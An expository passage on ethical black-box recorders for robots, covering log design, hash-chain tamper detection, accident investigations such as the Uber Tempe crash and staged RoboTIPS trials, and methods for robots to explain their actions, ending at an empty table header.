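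The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for building AI systems, proposes a broader ethical black box that stores the behaviour of both the system and the operator, together with the effects. For example, an automated car would record what its driver does. For a home robot, the minimum would be a required field that shows whether the software or a person was in control and identifies the person's session, so that investigators could match it with the operator's own records. It would be better to add an entry whenever control changes than to take a reading every 2 seconds, since a person can take over and let go again between readings.

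### Damage and tampering

Each record ends with a checksum, a short number that the recorder calculates from everything else in the record. Anyone reading the record can repeat the calculation. If the result differs from the stored checksum, the record has changed, for example because the memory card is faulty.

The draft calls for a 64-bit hash (a fixed-length number computed from data of any length) but allots it only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold four bits each, or 32 in total. Thirty-two bits are enough to detect accidental damage, because random damage would produce the right hash only about once in 4.3 billion times. But two manufacturers could resolve the contradiction differently, and then software written for one recorder would reject every record from the other.

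Neither length protects against tampering. The method of calculation is public and uses no secret, so someone who changes a record can also replace its checksum with a newly calculated one. Each checksum covers only one record, so deleting a whole record leaves the other checksums correct. The count in the "data data" record would then be one too high, but that count is just as easy to change.

A chain of cryptographic hashes makes this much harder. A cryptographic hash function is one for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The recorder calculates the first hash from the first entry. It calculates every later hash from the new entry *and* the previous hash:

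h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ + entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ + entry 3)

H is the hash function, and "+" means joining the two pieces end to end. Suppose the home robot stores three entries, and someone at the manufacturer later changes the distance in the first from 0.28 to 0.08 metres to suggest that the cat had jumped right in front of the scanner. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

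| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distance 0.28 m | 7a1f | e4d9 |
| 2. Turn left | c03e | 1b66 |
| 3. Elbow current rises | 58b2 | 90ac |

If the forger changes only the distance, the first entry no longer matches its hash, 7a1f. If the forger also replaces that hash with e4d9, the second entry's hash, c03e, no longer matches, because the recorder calculated it from 7a1f. The forger therefore has to replace every hash, including the last, which changes from 58b2 to 90ac. If the robot sent 58b2 to the owner's insurer on the evening of the accident, the insurer can compare it with 90ac and see that someone has altered the log.

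Without that outside copy, a manufacturer that controls the only log could alter it undetected. It could rebuild the whole chain with matching hashes, or cut off the third entry, and the first two would still match theirs. A digital signature helps. The recorder signs the latest hash with a secret key kept in a protected chip, and nobody without the key can produce a valid signature for a forged chain. But the chip's maker may have kept a copy of the key.

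Because the store has a fixed size, the recorder eventually overwrites the first entries and the chain loses its beginning. The recorder can keep the hash of the last entry it overwrote, so that an investigator can check the surviving entries from there.

Even an intact chain with an outside copy proves only that the entries have not changed since the recorder made them. If the scanner was faulty and the cat was asleep in another room, the 0.28 is wrong even though its hash is correct. A hash also can't show that the controller never passed some of its data to the recorder, and it can't restore an original value that someone has overwritten.

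### Aircraft, cars and other robots

Winfield and colleagues modelled their ethical black box on two older devices. A flight data recorder stores readings from an aircraft's instruments and controls throughout the flight. A car's event data recorder stores data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. According to their 2020 chapter, a flight recorder usually holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may hold as little as 30 seconds. Like both devices, the ethical black box would be built to survive an accident.

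The capacities of car and aircraft recorders suit the accidents they record. Most car crashes last only seconds and cause a jolt, so a recording of the few seconds around the jolt is often enough. An aircraft fault may develop over several hours, and a crash usually ends the recording. Robots among people have both kinds of accident, as well as accidents that nobody notices until the next day. By then, the robot has been recording over its old data since the accident. A robot therefore needs to keep a longer record than a car does, and even 25 hours may not be enough.

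Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, built a recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. It uses a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, with a database on its memory card. They designed it with its own power supply, so that it does not depend on the robot's. The draft standard prescribes a list of fields, but for this recorder engineers write a configuration file that lists the data their robot produces, with a maximum frequency for each. A small program called a filter reads data from each of the robot's communication systems, converts it to a common form, adds a time if there isn't one, and stores the result. To move the recorder to another robot, engineers change the file and add filters where necessary.

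This is more flexible than the draft and probably more useful to the engineers who maintain the robots. Outside investigators would find it harder to use because the contents of the log vary from robot to robot, although each entry at least includes its variable names. A filter can also ignore changes that are too small to matter. This saves space, but somebody has to decide in advance what is too small, and an investigator who finds no entry for a minute must work out whether something happened that was not recorded. Mitrevski and colleagues had tested the system only in a laboratory that imitated the hospital, and did not yet know how much storage it would need in the hospital itself.

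Many robots already have a kind of recorder in their software. ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, is a widely used collection of open-source software for robots. Its programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. One topic might carry the laser readings and another the speed commands for the wheels. A tool called rosbag2 records the topics an engineer selects, saving each message to a file with the time. Engineers can later replay the messages in their original order. Because rosbag2 records messages at whatever rate they arrive, it would capture the cup accident in far more detail than the draft's default.

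Engineers built the recorder for debugging, which makes its files weak as evidence. Somebody has to switch it on. It stores only what programs send to one another, so it misses any decision that a program makes but doesn't send. Anyone with access to the computer can delete the file.

| Recorder | What it stores | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | Readings from instruments and controls throughout the flight | The last 17 to 25 hours |
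| Car event data recorder | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash | As little as 30 seconds |
| 2022 draft standard | Fields from a fixed list, nearly all of them optional | Until the store is full; about 24 days on 64 gigabytes in the example above |
| Mitrevski and colleagues | Whatever engineers list in the configuration file | Until the robot overwrites the data; the plan is to copy them to a server after each mission |
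| ROS 2 (rosbag2) | All messages on the selected topics | Until someone stops the recording or the disk is full, in the ordinary mode |

The best design would probably combine features of several of these, and it could be built with existing technology. It would have a short list of required fields that any investigator can read and a configurable part for everything else, with the configuration file stored in the log. Recording would start whenever the robot starts.

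### Recording what an AI model received and produced

When a large AI model chooses a robot's actions, the log ought to contain the model's inputs and outputs and its exact version, since a later version may respond differently to the same image. The draft's robot record has fields for images and for commands in words, but none for a model's version or its full output. (Whether such a log can explain the model's choice is a separate problem.)

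*LogLook* (2026) describes a system that keeps some of this. A general-purpose AI model plans a robot arm's actions, and the software logs a line for each one. The line gives the action's number, the command, and two measurements taken immediately afterwards: how far the gripper's fingers are open and how high the end of the arm is. If the path-planning software rejected the command, the line records that the arm did not carry it out. The system also keeps every note the model writes about its target and plan, word for word.

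Such a log is compact and would help an investigator. The notes may be mistaken, because they are the model's own account of what it is doing. The measurements also do not show whether an action achieved its purpose. Fingers that stop 4 centimetres apart may be holding the right cube, the wrong cube or something else of the same size. In *LogLook* the model has to judge this from the log and the camera images, and an investigator would have to do the same.

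*AUDITA* (2026) deals with harm caused by groups of autonomous systems that act for different parties. It describes its record as a successor to the ethical black box for such systems, one that "attributes as well as logs", meaning that it also works out how much of the harm each party's actions caused. It uses a shared ledger, in which several parties hold copies of the same chain of records. That would meet the need for an outside copy, as long as the parties do not collude. The larger claims are the developers' own, however. A "certified" record can still contain false readings, and attribution requires a causal model that may be wrong even if every entry is right.

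### A robot that reads its own recorder

Robohub gives four reasons for having a standard, one of which is that the recorder could help a robot answer when its user asks, "Why did you just do that?" To use the recorder this way, the robot has to read data from it, which breaks the rule that data flow only from the robot to the recorder. The draft acknowledges this conflict.

How serious a recording fault is depends on what the robot does with the log. If a separate program with no connection to the motors reads the log and speaks the answer, a fault can lead to a wrong answer but not directly to a wrong movement. A wrong answer can still do harm if the user acts on it. The danger is greater if the controller reads the log. *LogLook* gives the model the complete log before every decision. It is designed this way because, with an earlier kind of memory, the model received only its last eight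 actions and a note that it rewrote each time, and facts could get lost in the rewriting. But a false line in the log can now cause a wrong movement, so an investigator has to check the log as they would any of the robot's sensors.

The simplest solution is to keep two logs. The robot reads and writes a working log, which it can use to plan and to answer questions. A sealed recorder receives a copy of everything, including whatever the robot reads from the working log, and sends nothing back. The one-way rule then holds for the evidence, and the investigator can see what the robot had in its memory when it acted. The second log takes some extra storage, but the amount is negligible for text.

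### Has anyone adopted the draft?

Winfield promised further versions in 2022. *Publications and useful links*, which lists publications up to 2025 from RoboTIPS, the project in which he and Jirotka developed the recorder, includes the 2022 draft but no later one.

The University of Oxford's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots* reports that the project presented the draft to robotics experts and policy makers at a round table with a British parliamentary group on data analytics. The idea has also spread among researchers, as the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* and *AUDITA* show. However, the known recorders come from the researchers who proposed them or from close colleagues. RoboTIPS put one in a Pepper robot for a staged accident in July 2022. Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD* describes a follow-on project that applies the idea to conversations between people and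 robots. No manufacturer is yet known to sell a robot with a recorder built to the draft, and manufacturers have little reason to include one unless a buyer or a law requires it.

A later recorder from the same project shows how much practical work remains. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) fitted one to an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to lift heavy loads. It sent 12 values a second over a wireless link to a laptop, which stored them in a plain table. These included elbow torque and the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles, for which the draft has no dedicated fields. On the day of the test, the muscle readings were missing because of a minor fault. When the team cut the exoskeleton's power, as planned, all the values in the log fell to zero.

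A row of zeros can mean either that the robot has lost power or that the recorder has failed. The team's remedy was a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The draft doesn't include a heartbeat.

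## How do investigators get from a record to a cause?

According to Winfield and colleagues' 2020 chapter, accident investigators try to find out what happened, why, and what would stop it from happening again. A robot's record is most useful for establishing what happened. To find out why, investigators combine it with interviews, photographs and company documents. They also have to reason about things that did not happen, such as what the robot would have done with a working sensor. Preventing the next accident may have little to do with the robot, since the remedy could be a new cleaning routine or a second member of staff.

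Webb and colleagues, from the same project, write that the recorder becomes part of a safety mechanism only when people investigate, weighing its data against what witnesses and experts tell them. They add that nobody should take a robot's account of its own actions at face value.

### Why-because analysis

For the "why", the 2020 chapter adopts why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed for accidents in systems made up of people and machines. It goes roughly like this:

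1. Gather all the evidence, including testimony, the record, physical traces and the setting.
2. Sift out the facts, and look for physical evidence to back up testimony, which can be unreliable.
3. List which facts led to which outcomes. The list includes "unevents", meaning things that should have happened and did not.
4. Agree on the accident to be explained and put it at the top of a diagram. There may be more than one.
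5. Draw its causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and so on down.
6. Check the links with a counterfactual test.

To test whether A helped to cause B, investigators ask whether B would still have happened without A, with everything else as close as possible to the way it was. If it would have, they don't count A as a causal factor. In the earlier living room example, the cup would have stayed on the table if the robot had not turned, so the turn is a causal factor. The robot's WiFi connection is not, because the robot would have turned without it.

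According to the chapter, investigators can formally prove that a finished diagram is correct. The proof covers only the reasoning, so it can't show that the facts at the bottom of the diagram are true or that the cup would have stayed where it was.

### Rose and the missing alarm

The chapter tries out the method on its story of the woman with the care robot, adding names and evidence. Rose lives in a retirement complex, in a flat where sensors track her movements and send the data to the robot through a central hub. She falls in her kitchen, and her neighbour Barbara finds her some time later. The fictional investigators interview Rose, Barbara, a paramedic, the manager of the complex and Michelle, who had cleaned the flat that day. They also get a report from Rose's doctor and extract 24 hours of data from the ethical black box.

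Their diagram has two accidents at the top, the fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The evidence for the links comes from different places:

| Step in the explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Rose climbed on a chair, reached for a high cupboard and slipped | Rose |
| She was not wearing her fall-alarm bracelet | Interviews and first observations |
| After the fall, her voice was too weak to reach a robot more than two metres away | The paramedics' view of her condition |
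| The robot kept losing its connection to the hub | The record |
| The robot's camera and navigation sensors produced faulty data | The record |
| Disinfectant had damaged those sensors | An inference from the record and Michelle's account of her cleaning |
| The robot asked aloud for help with its connection | The record |
| Rose did not understand these requests | The investigators' guess |

The record matters here because none of the witnesses could have seen the lost connection. Without the record, the investigators would have known only that Rose was forgetful, the bracelet was unused and the robot seemed to wander aimlessly, and they might easily have blamed Rose for most of the failure.

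Some of the links are weaker than the chapter suggests. It says the loss of connection coincided with the fall, but the log doesn't record the fall and Rose remembers nothing after it. The investigators must have worked out the time some other way, perhaps from the last position the flat's sensors reported for her, though the chapter doesn't explain how. It also concludes that the robot was too far away to hear Rose call. Yet the paramedic saw the robot moving between the living area and the kitchen, so it may have come within two metres of her. Its logged positions could help to settle this, and its sound samples might show whether she called at all. To find out whether the disinfectant affected the sensors, somebody would have to examine them, or wipe down an identical robot every week and see what happens.

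The conclusion that the robot did not cause the fall is based on what Rose said. *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier version of the story, in which the woman has bruises on her legs that are consistent with the robot running into her. Given those bruises, the investigators would need the robot's position and touch readings to find out whether it hit her before the fall, after it or not at all.

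The counterfactual test also gives an awkward result, because two factors in the diagram fail it. The lost connection probably passes, since with a working connection the robot would have known where Rose was, received the data from the flat's sensors and been able to pass on an alarm. Forgetting the bracelet fails, because even if Rose had worn it, its signal would have had to travel to the robot through the hub, and nobody would have received it. The damage from the disinfectant also fails, because a robot with perfect sensors could not have sent the alarm either.

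When several faults would each have been enough to cause an outcome, removing any one of them does not change it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Investigators can deal with it by testing combinations of changes. If Rose had worn the bracelet *and* the connection had held, for example, help would probably have come. The chapter illustrates the same problem with the well-known Swiss cheese model, in which each safety measure is a slice and an accident happens when the holes line up. The safety measures in Rose's flat were not independent, because nearly all of them relied on the hub.

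The first recommendation is therefore a backup link through the mobile phone network, which the robot would also use to report a lost connection to an engineer instead of to Rose. The hub should also be able to make emergency calls itself by landline. Better microphones, a daily reminder about the bracelet and an end to the disinfectant come last because they would not have helped Rose that day, though they could help someone whose connection is working.

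This is a clear and useful demonstration of the method, but it does not test the method, because the same people wrote the evidence and the solution.

### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

The RoboTIPS project later staged accidents for investigators who did not know what had caused them. The one it describes most fully took place in Bristol in February 2024 and involved the powered exoskeleton from the previous section. Volunteers played the parts and made up their own lines. Only the man wearing the exoskeleton knew the whole scenario beforehand. Two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved, and had the rest of the day to work out what had happened.

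In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift heavy boxes onto high shelves in a warehouse while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul pushed him with the exoskeleton's strength, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor until a box falls on his face and knocks him out. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from shielding his face. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

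For the scuffle, the log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, so the investigators thought that Paul might not have pushed Mike. They had low confidence in this, partly because the readings from the muscle sensors were missing. The recorder also took its 12 values only once a second, so a shove lasting three tenths of a second had about a 30% chance of coinciding with a reading. The log covered only the elbows, and a man can push someone over with his shoulder or a straight arm.

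For the falling box, the investigators were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power, because every value in the log had dropped to zero. In the trial's report, Winfield and colleagues call this "clear and unambiguous evidence", but they also propose the heartbeat signal because zeros are ambiguous.

Whether the zeros prove a power loss depends on where they came from. A small computer in the exoskeleton sent the readings to a laptop over Bluetooth. If that computer also lost power, the laptop would have received nothing and filled the gap with zeros, just as it would have if the Bluetooth link had broken. If the computer kept running, it read the zeros from sensors that had stopped working, and they are better evidence of a power loss. The report doesn't specify which happened. The zeros can't just mean that Paul's arms had stopped moving, because two of the values were elbow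 temperatures, and a motionless elbow in a heated building is not at zero degrees.

The other evidence is more helpful than the report suggests. In the scenario, Paul couldn't move his arms and the paramedic found the exoskeleton stiff. A lost data link would not explain this, but a crash of the exoskeleton's controller might. So the investigators had good grounds for saying that the machine had failed, and somewhat weaker grounds for saying that its power had failed. They happened to be right, since the team had cut the power on purpose. For safety, the team did this while Paul was not moving a box, so the finding that the power failed *during* a lift must come from the story, not the log.

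The trial shows that two people can do such an investigation in a day and reach sensible recommendations, such as a design that doesn't freeze under load when the power fails. The investigators found the muscle and control data hard to understand and wanted software to plot or replay it. They thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, but they also saw a danger in starting with it, because a log is persuasive but incomplete.

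One staged case can't show that the recorder made the investigators more accurate. Paul had told them that the machine stopped responding, so they might have reached the same conclusion from the interviews alone. To find out, the project could give one team the interviews and the log and another team only the interviews, and repeat this over a dozen different accidents. Staged accidents suit such an experiment because the organisers know the true cause. It would also be better to use outside investigators, because the lead investigator, Carl Macrae, though an expert on accident investigation, co-wrote the 2020 chapter that proposed the method. Winkle and colleagues had planned to keep the project's researchers off the investigating team in the first of these trials.

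The other trials are less well documented. RoboTIPS reports that in July 2022, after a pilot in April, two investigators "correctly deduced" the role of a Pepper care robot in an accident acted out by five volunteers. The project promised a full report, but *Publications and useful links* does not list one. In June 2023, investigators examined a scenario in which a girl had become so attached to her robot dog that it caused her stress, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation, since it would have been wrong to subject a child to the harm, and says the log helped the investigators find the cause of the misbehaviour. These results are encouraging, but they come from the recorder's developers, and the short accounts don't separate what the log contributed from what the witnesses said.

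### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a record of the kind that an ethical black box is supposed to provide, decisions included:

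| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
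| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alert sounds, plan to slow down gradually |
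| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It predicted where an object would go from the object's type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. So although the woman was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history. It also treated anything in the class "other" as stationary, and its design did not account for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

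When the software at last found her in the car's path, it applied a rule for emergencies. If avoiding a collision needed harder braking than 7 metres per second squared, it held off for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. A rough calculation shows why the rule applied. The car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres away from her. To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car must decelerate at

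v² / 2d = 19.3² / (2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 metres per second squared.

The police found that the car could manage about 9 on that road. A second later, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's limit, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph in the last two and a half seconds for a right turn, under a plan that the software had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. Anyone who saw only the speeds would conclude that it was reacting to the woman. Investigators could identify the turn because the system stored its plans as well as its movements, which is a good argument for making the decision field in a recorder compulsory.

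The record also helped the NTSB check the operator's account. She said that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the system, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes, and for most of the last six seconds. The camera did not capture what she was looking at, but streaming companies' records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

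Another recording could have misled investigators in the driver's favour, because the camera captured less in the dark than a person can see. In the video from this forward-facing camera, the woman who was hit becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But when the police repeated the scene at night with an officer and a bicycle, the person driving could see the officer from 637 feet away. That is almost nine times the car's distance from the woman when the software declared an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

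To get from these facts to causes, the investigators needed to test what would have happened under different conditions. Uber had set the car's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving, so Volvo simulated what that braking would have done. Across 20 variations of the woman's movements, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

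Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, provided a better check by driving a standard Volvo of the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

So the operator's inattention, the switched-off brakes and the software's design all pass the test, which does not rank them. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's poor safety management, the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Someone else could accept every fact in the report and put Uber first. The case comes close to what research cited in the 2020 chapter calls a "moral crumple zone", in which human operators take the blame for failures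 they only partly controlled.

Much of what the NTSB criticized Uber for could not have been in any on-board recorder. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and a log may show one person in the car but not that there used to be two. Uber had no manager responsible solely for safety. Supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras pointed at operators, although the checks they did make had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The investigators learned these things from interviews and company documents. They also had to ask Uber why it had switched off Volvo's automatic braking system. Uber answered that its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and that the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands.

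Uber supplied the driving data itself, but investigators could check some of it against Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, which had recorded some of the same movements. The two sets of data agreed. Investigators could not make this check on a home robot with a single recorder.

### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

A flight recorder is useful because of the institutions around it. The first national agency for investigating air accidents dates from 1915. Countries have agreed on rules for investigations, airlines have safety departments, and training helps crews give a competent account of what went wrong. An accident with a cheap robot in a private home has none of this support. The main witness may be a child, or a woman like Rose who remembers nothing. Webb and colleagues recognize this and don't assume that aviation's practices will transfer directly.

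Investigations are also expensive. For an accident like Rose's, the 2020 chapter recommends a team of five: a lead investigator, an expert on human-robot interaction, an expert on robot technology, a manager from the place where it happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. A week's work from each would total 25 working days and cost more than a $4,900 humanoid. Nobody will do this for every minor accident, such as a broken cup. But the chapter quotes a motto from aviation, "anybody's accident is everybody's accident", which also applies to home robots. Thousands of homes may have the same robot with the same software, so a fault found in one can be fixed in all of them.

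The chapter also points out that national agencies do only a small part of the investigating, even in aviation. Airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of investigations a year, mostly into minor incidents and near misses, and finish them in days or weeks. Such in-house investigations seem a more realistic model for robots. A hospital or a retirement complex with a dozen robots could train someone to read the logs and ask the right questions. A family with one robot would need the manufacturer or an outside service to do this.

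Aviation separates finding causes from assigning blame so that people will speak openly. Information from a major air accident investigation may be used only to improve safety, and airlines usually keep their own safety reports out of disciplinary proceedings. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The agency describes this rule as covering the reports and doesn't mention the underlying data.

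The ethical black box is supposed to serve both purposes. Winkle and colleagues say that its data should help in "establishing accountability and responsibility", while the 2020 chapter, by the same six people, presents the separation of learning from blame as standard practice. A manufacturer that expects to see its robot's log in court has a reason to record as little as possible, which the optional fields of the draft standard would allow. But if the law kept every log out of court, an injured guest might have no evidence at all. One compromise would be to protect what people tell safety investigators and leave the log open to both sides. That would keep witnesses talking, though it would do nothing to reassure the manufacturer. (How courts and regulators use such evidence is a matter for a later section.)

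Who investigates a robot accident depends on the kind of robot and where it is used. In the United States, the NTSB could investigate an accident with a self-driving car, and had investigated five by 2020. In England, a care home could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care, or to the Health and Safety Executive, since a care home is also a workplace. Winfield and colleagues doubted in 2020 that either had the necessary expertise, and they found no body that would investigate an accident with a robot in a private home. In 2026, a litigator writing on Mondaq still saw no coherent US framework for home humanoids.

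That leaves the manufacturer, which would be investigating its own product. The chapter expresses the hope that responsible companies would bring in outside experts, and calls for every robot to carry a label with its make, model and manufacturer's contact details. It describes a record of all such accidents and near misses as even more urgent than new investigation branches, since this would at least provide statistics on their number and type. Such a public register would cost far less than an investigating agency, and it would show whether there are enough accidents to justify one.

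## How can a robot answer "Why did you do that?"

Even without an investigator, the owner of the broken cup can ask the robot. If a hand-written program or a planner chose its actions, software can often work out an answer from the record in seconds. It can follow the record backwards from the action to the goal behind it, or it can change something in the record and calculate what the robot would have done instead. Many researchers now also use a language model to put the answer into ordinary words. This makes answers easier to read, but it can add errors that the record does not contain. (Robots run by neural networks are the subject of the next section.)

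### From the action back to the goal

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built a prototype of something that Charisi and colleagues, among others, had called for: a button that a user can press to question a robot about its choices. It works for robots with a *belief-desire-intention* program. Beliefs are what the program takes to be true, perhaps wrongly. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing, together with the steps it has chosen. The programmer writes plans in this form:

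event : {guard} ← steps

The robot carries out the steps when the event happens, if the guard follows from its current beliefs and goals. For a robot that clears rubble, the event might be the new goal of holding rubble, the guard might be the belief that the robot is at position (5, 5), where the rubble lies, and the only step might be to lift.

While the program runs, it logs certain events, such as creating an intention, finding that a guard is true, selecting a plan or performing an action. Logging the program's entire state at every step would slow it down. Koeman and colleagues mention an earlier tool for answering why-questions about ordinary Java programs, which was unsuitable for runs longer than a few minutes. Their own software mainly stores changes to the state and can use them to rebuild the state as it was at any moment.

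When the user asks why the robot lifted the rubble, the software works backwards:

1. It finds the log entry for the lift.
2. It finds the most recent entry, within the same intention, where the program selected a plan that includes the lift.
3. It gives the reasons for selecting that plan, which are that the guard was true and the event had happened.

The answer stops there unless the user clicks on part of it to ask for more. Clicking on the belief about the position, for example, shows the reason for that belief. If the user keeps clicking, every chain of reasons ends either in something the robot perceived or in a belief or goal that the programmer gave it at the start.

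A robot may switch between several goals, so the latest plan in the log may have nothing to do with the lift. The software therefore gives each intention a number and skips entries that belong to other intentions.

Most users would find the log hard to read. In one printed excerpt, the program uses seven entries to record adopting a single goal, holding rubble. The button's output omits most of this detail, and a dictionary that programmers write for each application translates the rest, so that "enactRoute(route2, t2)" becomes "enact route2 with target t2".

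Koeman and colleagues also chose not to include the success of earlier steps as a reason for a later one. The fourth step of a plan happens only if the first three have succeeded, but they judged that users don't generally think of this as part of the explanation. That seems right for "Why did you lift the rubble?", but the failure of an earlier step may be the whole answer to "Why didn't you call for help?" They acknowledge this limitation, and the prototype does not handle why-not questions.

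There is little evidence that the button is useful. Koeman and colleagues tried it on tutorial programs and on a program that guides an inspection drone between the legs of an oil rig. The drone program's developers said the explanations would be useful to their users, who are experts in drones and offshore inspection, but no users had tried the button.

A person who asks "why?" may also have different beliefs about the facts from the robot. Dennis and Oren describe a method for finding such differences in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*. The person and the program each have an account of the beliefs, plans and outside events behind an action, and they reveal these accounts to each other bit by bit until they find where the accounts differ. This could save the user from clicking through a long chain of reasons that both sides already agree on.

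### Why this and not that?

Explanations from behaviour trees had a similar gap. According to Love and colleagues, an early method could answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a branch of the tree above the current action, but it couldn't answer "Why didn't you do that?" Their 2025 method takes questions of the form why(A, B), where A is what happened and B is what the person expected instead, and searches for changes that would have produced B.

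The robot in the living room makes a good example, because its log showed why it turned but not why it turned *left*. Suppose its behaviour tree has these parts:

- When the robot picks up laundry, a node called "choose destination" selects the wardrobe for clean laundry and the washing machine for dirty laundry.
- As the robot drives, a fallback node first tries a sequence: check that nothing is nearer than 30 centimetres, then drive on.
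- If the sequence fails, a node called "avoid" turns the robot towards the side where its destination lies.

The wardrobe is on the left and the washing machine on the right. According to the log, the laundry was clean, the destination was the wardrobe and the distance was 0.28 metres.

The software first builds a causal model, which is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each node of the tree has one variable for whether it ran and another for the result it returned. Action nodes have a third for what they decided. The software can draw many of the arrows from the rules of the tree alone. For instance, "drive on" runs only if the distance check succeeds, so an arrow leads from the result of the check to whether "drive on" runs. For the other arrows, a programmer has to specify which variables each node reads or changes and how things in the robot's surroundings affect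 one another.

The model also has to represent time, because a tree can change the variables it reads. With only one copy of each variable, a variable such as the destination could end up as a cause of itself, so the software makes several copies and numbers them in order. Destination₀ is the value before "choose destination" runs, and destination₁ is the value afterwards.

The owner's question is why(decision = left, decision = right). The software restores the values from the moment of the turn, changes one of the earlier variables and recalculates everything that depends on it. Then it undoes the change and tries the next one:

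| Change | What the robot would have done | Does it turn right? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance is 0.50 m instead of 0.28 m | The check succeeds and the robot drives on | No |
| The distance check succeeds regardless of the reading | The robot drives on | No |
| "Avoid" does not run | The robot does not turn | No |
| Destination is the washing machine instead of the wardrobe | "Avoid" turns the robot right | Yes |

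Only the last change produces a right turn, so the robot answers, "I turned left because I was going to the wardrobe. If I had been going to the washing machine, I would have turned right." If the owner had asked why the robot turned left rather than not turning at all, the answers would have come from the first three rows instead of the last.

The owner may then ask, "Why the wardrobe?" The causal model covers only one tick of the tree, so the software goes back through earlier ticks to the moment when the robot chose its destination. The software finds that the robot had classed the laundry as clean and would have chosen the washing machine if it had classed it as dirty. If the laundry was actually dirty, the robot's mistake at the laundry basket several minutes earlier contributed to the cup breaking.

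This is a counterfactual test like the one accident investigators use, but it is more exact because the software can rerun the node's code with a different input. The test can't determine whether a right turn would have saved the cup, since that depends on what was on the right.

When no single change produces the expected outcome, the software tries pairs of changes, then groups of three, up to a set limit. The number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 177 variables, each with two alternative values, has 354 single changes to try but 62,304 pairs. The search stops at the smallest number of changes that works, which keeps the answers short but can leave out a fault. In the story of Rose's fall, it would probably report the lost connection and stop before testing the forgotten bracelet.

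None of the answers about the cup mentions the robot's elbow, because the program has no variable for the elbow's reach that the search could change. Love and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when a programmer forgets to specify that a node changes a certain variable. The search then misses the explanations that depend on that connection, and its answer includes no warning to the user.

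### How well does the search work?

Love and colleagues tested their method in simulation. They ran a tree twice, changing one variable for the second run, and found the first point where the robot behaved differently. Then they asked the software why, and counted a success if its answers included the changed variable.

They first did this with 450 randomly generated combinations of a small tree and its surroundings. They then used a larger tree of 33 nodes for the memory exercise in which a robot shows a person a sequence of symbols to repeat. For this they simulated five users: one typical, one frustrated, one inattentive, one slow to react and one forgetful.

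| Test | Pairs of runs | Pairs with different behaviour | Changed variable found | Answers per question, average (most) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
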